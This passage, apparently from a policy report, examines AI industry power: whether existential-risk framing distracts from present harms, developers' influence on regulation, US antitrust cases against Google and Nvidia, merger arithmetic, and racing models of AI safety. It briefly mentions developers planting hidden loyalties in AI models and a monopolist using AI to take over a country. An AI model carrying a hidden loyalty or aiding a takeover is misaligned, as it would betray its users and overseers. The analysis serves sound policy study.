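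Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and larger experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. In that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

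This is good evidence against the idea that alarming news makes the public care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. It shows very little about lawmakers, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Someone answering a survey can rate both kinds of risk as high, but a committee with one hearing a month has to choose between biological weapons and hiring software. Reading five headlines once is also a much weaker influence than years of meetings with companies and campaigners.

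The evidence on governments is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Riekeles and von Thun complain that the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, offered nothing meaningful on dominant companies. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, insisted in a speech alongside the summit that present harms needed action too. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes a wider pattern in which political energy gathers around speculative future systems. But it mentions a counterexample, the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms and also has a section on the risks of the largest models. Caffarra points out that the Act does not deal with market power, though distraction may not be the reason, because the EU already had competition law and a separate law for dominant digital platforms.

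### Whether developers shape the rules in their favour

The critics' complaint about influence does not depend on their complaint about distraction. If the most advanced models are the danger, the companies that make them become the obvious experts. Riekeles and von Thun think the emphasis on "frontier" models at Bletchley gave those companies a privileged position, and they note that the testing agreement reached there was voluntary. AI Now Institute makes the same point about the American and British government bodies for AI safety, which worked out testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. This cooperation may be innocent, because a government with no legal right to inspect models can test them only with the owners' consent, but needing that consent still lets the owners set terms.

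AI Now also compares what companies asked for in public with what they did when a law was near. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill would damage California's economy, and the governor vetoed it.

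Some critics say that large companies want strict rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. But SB 1047 applied only to the largest developers, so it would have been a poor way to keep small ones out, and much of the industry fought it. Critics also say that companies praise regulation in general but resist any law that would bind them, and this accusation fits the record better. It describes OpenAI's behaviour closely and Anthropic's in part.

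The record, though, consists of only a few public episodes that a critic selected, without spending figures or lists of meetings, so it is better evidence of inconsistency than of influence. AI Now thinks the politicians fell in line with the industry, but they may simply have agreed with it.

Critics made the same argument again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards, and that governments coordinate with China. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects that every proposal suits Anthropic, which was leading the race and already did the kinds of testing it wanted the government to require of others. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for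 an AI pause self-serving* welcomes the appeal but suggests it may be an attempt to get ahead of binding laws such as California's. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver added to such suspicions.

People who want less regulation also question his motives. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* includes the investor David Sacks among them. One camp expects the companies to escape regulation and the other expects them to obtain too much of it, so they can't both be right about what the companies want.

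Safety advocates often reply that some developers ask for rules that would cost them money. Anthropic eventually gave SB 1047 hedged support, and it committed to the outside evaluators before any rival did. But a cost is weak evidence of good faith if it falls harder on competitors, and a company in the lead loses less from a slowdown than the companies trying to catch it. A developer would give stronger evidence by accepting a rule that it could not withdraw from and that was enforced by someone it did not pay.

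The embedded evaluators do not yet meet that standard. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work in the same office would sooner or later apply for a job there, and the money to match Anthropic's salaries would probably come from Anthropic's own funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf's objection is therefore mostly to who appoints and pays the evaluators, which a law could change without removing them.

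### Who decides what gets built

Suppose an employer buys a program to screen job applicants. A safety rule may require the seller to check it for bias and keep records. The rule is the same whether the seller has 1 per cent of the market or 90 per cent, and whether or not applicants or staff wanted the program. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of efforts to make AI easier to understand and use. They value that work, but say it avoids the political question of who should control the technology and for whose benefit.

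Acemoglu and Johnson supply the economic reasoning in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that the same advances in technology can replace workers or make them more productive, and that the people with the most power usually decide which. In their account, ordinary people have shared in the gains when unions, governments and other counterweights were strong enough to influence that decision.

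The criticism is accurate about most existing safety rules, including company frameworks whose thresholds don't depend on who controls a model. It is less accurate about safety rules in general, because a law that forbids a dangerous model or a harmful use affects what companies build. AI Now itself wants strict bans on the most harmful uses of AI, which would be rules about what systems do.

Antitrust has much the same limitation. If employers will pay for software that replaces clerks, five competing developers may all build it, perhaps faster than one would. Competition changes the direction of technology only when a lack of competitors was keeping an alternative off the market. AI Now's example is the chip designer ARM, which stayed independent after Nvidia's attempt to buy it failed, and later listed its shares successfully. This is evidence that ARM could prosper alone, but not that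 it built anything Nvidia would have stopped.

Publishing models shifts less control than many people hope. In AI Now Institute's *Open Source*, Whittaker explains that Signal uses a small open model to find and blur faces in photographs, which runs on the user's phone and sends nothing to a cloud company. But training a large model still takes enormous amounts of data, labour and computing. Elmqvist and colleagues want workers and communities to help design AI systems, but they focus on systems built on existing large models because no community could realistically afford to train one.

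Some people concerned with AI safety now also ask the critics' question. In an interview that Qureshi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a speaker expects organisations with better AI to gain practical control over which systems get built, how people deploy them and who benefits. The speaker imagines these organisations gaining control more by swaying public opinion and making deals than by force.

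### Authority, even when the company is competent

Whittaker asks why a handful of people should make decisions for everyone "without some form of democratic governance and oversight". This objection applies even if those people behave well. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei has a conscience, but still does not think he should set the pace of AI. Safety tests can't settle the objection, because they can't establish that a company had the right to decide for everyone, even if it decided well.

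In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and soon reinstated him. Caffarra observes that Microsoft emerged with a non-voting seat on the board. The public had no part in these decisions. Riekeles and von Thun took the episode as proof that governments cannot leave such companies to regulate themselves.

However, every private company makes decisions that nobody voted on, and most people don't want to vote on the design of a car, so the objection needs a limit. Marciniak's conditions for dangerous private governance provide a reasonable one. They would cover an opaque model that a whole civil service depended on, but not a photo editor with ten competitors.

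Antitrust only partly answers the democratic objection. Breaking one developer into five would give customers more choice and each owner less power, but voters still would not have elected any of them. Riekeles and von Thun admit that even a competitive market would have few providers of large models, because the models cost so much to make. They therefore propose either fiduciary duties, which would require a provider to act in other people's interests, as a trustee does, or public utility status, which would require it to treat customers fairly and operate safely. A fiduciary duty would be hard to apply to a company whose millions of users want incompatible things. Utility regulation is more familiar, but it would not change who owns the company.

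The critics also have to decide how far to trust the state. AI Now describes an American government that has taken citizens' data in the name of efficiency and unlawfully dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce competition law. Giving that government more control over AI would not obviously make AI more democratic. AI Now puts much of its hope outside government, above all in organised workers, who can bargain over how their employers use AI. It also points to local campaigns that led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. These campaigns gave people a say over construction near their homes but not over what the models running there would do, and a company can often build somewhere else.

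The Open Markets Institute is more willing to rely on national governments, but wants them to set priorities, starting with threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions. It also wants them to use existing laws first and create new laws or agencies only where strictly necessary.

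## How antitrust law would be applied to AI companies

Under American antitrust law, the government has two main ways to challenge a powerful company. It can bring a monopolisation case over how the company gained or kept its position, or a merger case over how buying another company would affect competition. Power alone is not grounds for either case, and a court can order changes only after the government proves a violation in a particular market.

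### Proving monopolisation

Under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by improperly shutting out rivals. A company that became a monopolist through a better product, good management or luck has not broken the law. The Supreme Court stated this test in *United States v. Grinnell* in 1966. Section 1 covers agreements that restrict competition, including those between rivals.

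The government recently won such a case against Google's advertising business. Many websites manage their advertising space with a Google program called DFP and sell it through AdX, a Google exchange that holds an auction each time a page loads. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had monopolised the markets for both kinds of product, mainly by tying one product to the other. She rejected the government's claim about a third market and did not find that Google had harmed competition merely by buying the companies the products came from.

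Nvidia is the most likely defendant among AI companies. If its share of the market for AI processors is still 80 per cent or more, a court would probably find that it has monopoly power. The Justice Department has been investigating its conduct for years. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers*, officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and another line of processors. That would resemble Google's tying. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a further suspicion that Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips.

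The department has not sued. If it did, Nvidia could argue that some of its behaviour has an innocent explanation, since it has said that it gives chips first to the customers likely to use them soonest. It could also argue that the market includes the processors Google designs with Broadcom, which would reduce Nvidia's share.

A case against a model developer would be much harder, because the government would struggle to show that any of them has monopoly power.

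### Whether AI models are a monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reply directly to Narechania's claim that machine learning is a natural monopoly. Both also work with the Center for AI Safety, so the dispute is not simply between people who worry about safety and people who worry about competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. OpenAI and Anthropic traded places again in 2026.

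Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for its o3 model, released in April 2025, and $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released that August. The price fell eightfold in about four months, not the roughly eight that Goldstein and Salib report. A monopolist would have had little reason to cut its price so quickly.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that competitors can imitate a leading AI model for much less than the original cost to train. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on the training run for V3, a better model released in late 2024. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the run possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's published methods. They cite an estimate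 that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

Imitators also benefit from the way models improve with computing power. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law:

error ∝ (computing power)^(−a)

In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a, the exponent relating a model's error in predicting text to the computing power used to train it, is about 0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then have an error only about 12 per cent higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). The leader has to spend enormous sums for a modest advantage, and others soon catch up. But a model that predicts text slightly better can be much more likely to finish a week's work without a serious mistake, so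 the leader may keep the most valuable customers.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit what the leading companies can charge. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these models lag the best ones by about six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at about three months. These comparisons cover only released models, but companies keep some of their strongest systems for internal use. A short lag is therefore better evidence about prices than about whether one company could secretly gain a decisive lead.

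The argument for natural monopoly also depends on fixed costs being large relative to demand. Goldstein and Salib estimate that a $1 billion training run and $5 billion of computing to serve customers could bring in more than $10 billion of revenue, which leaves room for several sellers. Anthropic's accounts support them so far, as its infrastructure costs were twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but about 55 per cent of revenue a year later. This could change if developers compete by training ever larger models. In markets where companies can win customers by spending more on research, fixed costs tend to grow with demand, and the number of companies may stay small however large the market becomes.

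Goldstein and Salib also doubt von Thun and Riekeles's prediction that user data will entrench the leading developer. They argue that developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems more than many users. They admit that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical trades by watching people work.

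Even if a natural monopoly emerged, they would advise doing "nothing, at least for now". They argue that a period of high profits gives developers a reason to invest, and that a regulator setting prices and quality would have to guess which research would succeed. This argument is stronger against treating developers as utilities than against blocking mergers, because a regulator can block a merger without choosing a technology.

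The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Goldstein and Salib say that chips and cloud computing are substantially more concentrated than models, and they deliberately leave aside what happens when one company operates in several layers. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise calls the model layer more competitive than the layers beneath it. On present evidence, no developer has a monopoly in AI models, and the chip and cloud companies that supply developers are better targets for antitrust.

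### Proving that a merger is harmful

A merger case requires a prediction. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids an acquisition whose effect may be to lessen competition substantially, so the government can act before a monopoly exists. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually begin by measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

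HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A market with a single seller scores 10,000. Four companies with hypothetical shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give a score of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1* classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

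If two companies with market shares of a and b per cent merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. According to Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ*, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market. A company with 40 per cent could therefore trigger the presumption by buying a rival with 1.3 per cent, since 2 × 40 × 1.3 = 104. It would then have to persuade the court that the deal was harmless.

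These thresholds come from guidelines that the Biden administration issued in 2023 and the Trump administration kept. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed in February 2025 that they remained in effect (Mondaq, *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*), and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated them as current in its review of the third quarter of 2026. Guidelines do not bind judges, and according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), courts have cited the 2023 version almost entirely for principles that earlier versions also contained.

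By the same arithmetic, a breakup might not lower the index much. Splitting the company with 40 per cent into two equal companies lowers the total from 3,000 to 2,200, which is still highly concentrated. Splitting it into four lowers the total to exactly 1,800. A market of equal companies needs at least six to fall below the 1,800 threshold, and the frontier of AI has about four. A government that wanted an unconcentrated market in frontier models would have to break up existing developers and also attract new ones.

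The result also depends on how the agencies define the market. If four frontier developers each had 25 per cent, the index would be 2,500. If the agencies also counted slightly weaker models, because customers would readily switch to them, the four might have 15 per cent each and four other developers 10 per cent each. The index would then be 1,300, although the companies had not changed. Free models complicate this further, because they barely count in market shares based on revenue but can stop other companies from raising prices.

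A start-up that might become a serious rival in three years may have no sales, so buying it would not change the concentration index. The index also leaves out shareholdings, so Amazon and Google count as full competitors of Anthropic even though each owns more than a tenth of it.

### Partnerships and hiring deals

Those shareholdings are a problem for merger law because the cloud companies bought influence without buying the whole developer. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers' revenue, consultation rights and some exclusive rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. They warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers,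 deprive other companies of computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. In the report, the FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The Clayton Act covers purchases of part of a company, so a small stake is not automatically exempt. But the government would need to explain how the stake reduces competition, which is harder if the shares are non-voting. The commercial terms may be easier to challenge. A contract that stopped Anthropic from buying computing power elsewhere would clearly affect other cloud providers, though Anthropic already buys from several.

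Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the partnerships under UK merger law and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them. The lowest degree of control that the law covers is material influence, and the CMA decided in 2024 that Google had not gained it over Anthropic. That year it also decided that Amazon's deal fell outside its powers because Anthropic's British business was too small. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had long had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. These decisions were all about jurisdiction, so they leave open whether the partnerships harm competition. The CMA knew of the wider pattern, since according to Kirkwood it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies.

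Some large companies take no shares in a start-up and instead recruit its founders and researchers and pay for a licence to its technology. This kind of deal, often called an "acqui-hire", leaves the start-up as a legal shell or a much smaller business. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that these deals often do not have to be notified to competition authorities because no voting shares or productive assets change hands. Microsoft used such a deal to hire nearly everyone at the AI developer Inflection, including its chief executive. The CMA treated the deal as a merger and cleared it, while the European Commission reached no decision because of limits on its jurisdiction.

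American agencies have not yet acted against such a deal, although the sums can be very large. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* puts Nvidia's December 2025 agreement with the chip start-up Groq, which included hiring Groq's chief executive, at $20 billion. That is about 37 times the $535.5 million above which companies must report transactions that the notification law covers, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds In 2026 Annual Update* (2026). Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that the agencies are asking for public comment on hiring deals that companies may have designed to avoid reporting.

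A duty to report large hiring-and-licensing deals would close this gap without a new theory of competition. The agencies can already challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but they may hear about it only from the press, after the researchers have moved. Reporting would give officials time to review the deal before the start-up stopped competing.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition, and the Justice Department can still try to stop it. Hugging Face runs a website where developers download open-weight models and data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports a price of about $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain employees who join Nvidia. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

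The concentration index is of almost no use here, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models. The danger is that Nvidia could use one business to help the other, for example by making the most popular models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's, or by learning early which competing chips developers were trying. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story, reports that the Justice Department is looking into whether Nvidia would gain control of a main channel through which models reach developers. The 2023 guidelines help the government in such cases because, according to National Law Review, a market share above 50 per cent on one side of the deal counts as monopoly power and is a sufficient basis for a challenge.

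Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' chips, models and clouds. A court or agency could turn the pledge into an enforceable condition. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) finds that the agencies are more willing to accept conditions on conduct than they were recently, though Ferguson has said he dislikes settlements that need extensive monitoring. This condition would need a lot of monitoring, because a small delay in supporting a rival's chip could look like an ordinary engineering decision.

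The president can also replace the officials who decide whether to sue. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* notes that the previous head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left in February 2026 amid reports of clashes with the White House over mergers, and that the Supreme Court has since allowed presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners at will. President Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares. NDTV reports no sign that he has intervened in the investigation, but his power over these officials gives a company good reason to seek his favour.

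### What courts order after a company loses

Google has lost two monopolisation cases but kept every business the government wanted it to sell. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He instead barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute products including its search engine and Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The ban on exclusive contracts, an established antitrust remedy, therefore covered an AI product that did not yet have a monopoly of its own.

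In the advertising case, the government asked the court to make Google sell AdX and publish the logic by which DFP chooses a winning bid. Judge Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026. Her six-year order bars Google from tying the two products and requires it to give competing ad servers bids from AdX on the same terms as its own ad server. Websites will be able to take their data to a competitor, and an independent monitor will have access to Google's staff and source code. The government's expert estimated that ending one of the banned pricing rules would lower Google's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent, which is close to what rivals charge and would leave websites about $3.40 more per $100 of advertising.

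The government's main difficulty was proving causation. To justify a breakup, it had to show a significant causal connection between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly, which is more than it needs to prove a violation, according to National Law Review. The judge thought that lawful advantages accounted for too much of Google's position. She also wrote that "Lack of trust alone" could not justify a sale and that separating AdX would be messy and risky, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. She had doubted at trial that a suitable buyer existed, and was concerned that appeals could delay a sale for years while the market changed, according to Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup*.

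Critics think the remedy is far too weak. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, concludes that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. Investors seem to have been relieved by the earlier ruling, on search. Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* reports that Alphabet's share price rose 45 per cent in the year after it, although enthusiasm for AI must explain some of that. It is too soon to know whether the advertising order will bring in competitors. Google plans to appeal against part of the finding that it broke the law, and The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that the Justice Department is still considering its options.

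An AI company would have most of Google's defences, often in a stronger form. Even if the government proved that Nvidia had tied its chips to its networking equipment, it could not break up the company without also showing that the tie, more than Nvidia's software and long head start, had produced its monopoly. A model developer could argue that its research, products and data centres depend on one another, and that the market would change before any sale took place. The government filed its advertising case against Google in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and the appeals are still to come.

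Higher courts could take another view, and American companies have been broken up before, most famously the Bell telephone system. But no one should count on a court breaking up an AI company within the next few years. Blocking a merger is more realistic because the court doesn't have to separate businesses that already operate as one. If the government has serious doubts about Nvidia owning Hugging Face, it should act before the deal closes.

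### Rules that apply without a violation

Sitaraman and Narechania propose rules set in advance, which would not require proof of wrongdoing. The simplest is structural separation, which would bar a company from running both a cloud computing business and a business in the layers above it. Google could not run both Google Cloud and the Gemini models, and Microsoft would presumably have to give up either Azure or both its AI products and its stake in OpenAI. Sitaraman and Narechania like the rule partly because it is easy to enforce. An inspector would only need to check whether a company is in a forbidden business, not study millions of prices for signs of favouritism.

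Separation also ends useful combinations. Google developed its own AI processors while it was a cloud company and model developer, and Goldstein and Salib point out that those processors now challenge Nvidia. A rule confining each company to one layer might have protected Nvidia's position. Separation would also cut developers off from investors with the money and the motive to fund them.

A milder alternative is to let companies operate in several layers but require them to serve all customers equally. Cloud providers would have to publish uniform prices and accept any customer, and similar duties could apply to scarce chips and to models. The rule has to cover price as well as access, since a company could otherwise offer its service to a rival at a price no one would pay. Equal treatment would be harder to define for AI computing than for electricity because customers' purchases differ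 so much. Anthropic's contracts run for years and involve tens of billions of dollars, while a university might want a few hundred chips for a month.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI, shows what an equal-service duty would change. After Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models. Current law probably allows this. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, and the courts recognise only a narrow exception for a monopolist that stops dealing with a rival to destroy competition. Cursor would struggle to show that OpenAI is a monopolist, because it can buy models from Anthropic and others. An equal-service duty would require OpenAI to keep selling to Cursor on the same terms as to anyone else, even though doing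 so would now help a competitor.

Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. Sitaraman and Narechania compare them to the rule that lets people keep their telephone number when they switch companies. With common technical standards and no heavy charges for moving data, a developer could train a model on one cloud and run it on another. Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest federated learning, in which several companies improve a shared model while each keeps its own data, so that no single company gains all the benefit.

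Europe's experience suggests these rules need persistent enforcement. Mayer Brown reports that under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for dominant platforms, the European Commission has sent one mobile platform 56 formal interoperability requests and obtained no working technical solution. Judge Brinkema's order may become a useful test of such rules in the United States, because it imposes equal terms and technical connections on a company that had resisted both, and a monitor can read the code.

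### Size and political influence

None of these laws makes it illegal for a company to be large or to use its wealth to influence politics by lawful means. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year and together do about 6 per cent of the world's economic work. Competition keeps their profit margins at around 1 per cent, so none has market power and an antitrust agency would have no complaint about their prices. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as immensely powerful.

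Hidden loyalties in AI models mostly fall outside antitrust law too, because a developer does not need a large market share to plant one. Investigators might find fraud, espionage or a breach of contract, but they would have an antitrust case only if the scheme also harmed competition.

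## Whether more competitors make AI safer or more dangerous

Competition lawyers usually welcome a new competitor, because customers gain a choice and each existing company loses some power. Many safety researchers are less sure. If several developers want to reach the same goal first, each may cut its testing short for fear that the others will do so and get ahead. A government that blocked mergers or broke up companies could then make AI more dangerous by leaving more developers in the race.

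### A race in which caution costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this worry. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

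A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, a weak team can't improve its chances much by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. There, every team chooses

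s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both start at 0.8, a team that drops to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team's expected value is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

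The table shows the chance of disaster when e = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

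Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because the leader is less cautious when its lead is small. If everyone's capability is public and enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of only 0.2. In the model, ignorance is never worse than public or private knowledge, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. This complicates risk management, which relies on developers publishing test results. A company can report how well its safeguards work without revealing how close it is to its next model, but many current reports cover both.

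Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, which lowers enmity (e), and encouraging teams to merge. Halving the enmity in the two-team example removes the danger. The advice to merge contradicts antitrust policy. A merger between two frontier developers that each held 25 per cent of the market would raise the concentration index by 1,250 points, far above the 100-point threshold in the American merger guidelines.

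### The assumptions behind the result

The race in the model is dangerous largely because whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. But OpenAI and Anthropic have traded the lead several times, and the company in second place kept its customers and tried again. The smaller the penalty for coming second, the less a developer gains by skimping on safety. The model fits better if the first company to automate AI research would gain a lead nobody could close, which is possible but unproven.

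Safety also does nothing in the model except slow a team down. In practice, customers may pay for it, since a business will not keep using an AI agent that deletes its files. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as someone using an AI model to design a weapon.

In the model, a team with no competitors would be perfectly safe, because it would have no reason to choose anything below s = 1. The model does not account for a monopolist that makes an honest mistake or one that uses a working AI to take over a country. The second case would count as a success because the AI worked.

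The model also makes competition look too safe because, in the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several developers may build dangerous systems one after another. If each of five developers independently had a 2 per cent chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one would be 9.6 per cent, even if none of them were rushing.

Banking provides some evidence that competition can make firms less cautious. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley studied large American banks as they were losing their protection from competition. He found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. A bank that fails loses its licence, which is valuable when rivals can't easily enter the market. Keeley argued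 that competition had reduced the value of a licence, so banks had less to lose by taking risks.

The comparison with AI is loose. The American government insured most bank deposits, so depositors had little reason to leave a reckless bank, but investors in AI companies have no such guarantee. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed, so its owners have a great deal to lose even with strong competitors. Keeley could also compare many banks over many years, while nobody has a similar record of how AI developers' precautions changed as rivals appeared. The two cases are alike in that much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, as the losses from a failed bank fall partly on the insurer.

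### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) into one project, the most extreme way of ending the race. The paper is a rough research note with tentative conclusions.

A single project would end competition between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than the racing model implies. Teams inside the project might still compete. If the companies stayed separate, regulation could restrain them, and rivalry would give them reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that made them look responsible.

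Pooling the West's computing power in one project might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also struggle to stop it when stopping mattered most.

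The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a far more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might give spies more buildings and employees to exploit than several smaller projects would.

Forethought's main objection is that the project would concentrate power. With no other Western developer at the frontier, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, including a hidden loyalty. The project could keep its best models to itself, since it would not need to sell them to stay ahead. A president would also find it much easier to work closely with one project than with five, so the project and the government would be less independent of each other.

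Safeguards could reduce these dangers. For example, the project might let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law might bar it from lobbying. However, a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive, while a monopoly could stop sharing its models once it was powerful enough to ignore objections. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed nearly strong enough to prevent this.

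It concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but that nobody should be confident either way. The conclusion depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. The researchers put the chance below 10 per cent, and someone who thought it much higher could accept nearly all of their analysis and still prefer one project. They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is run. For instance, a government could keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any trained a much more capable model. It could also make the leader sell its rivals a model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, which would limit the lead without ending it.

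### Keeping powerful AI in few hands

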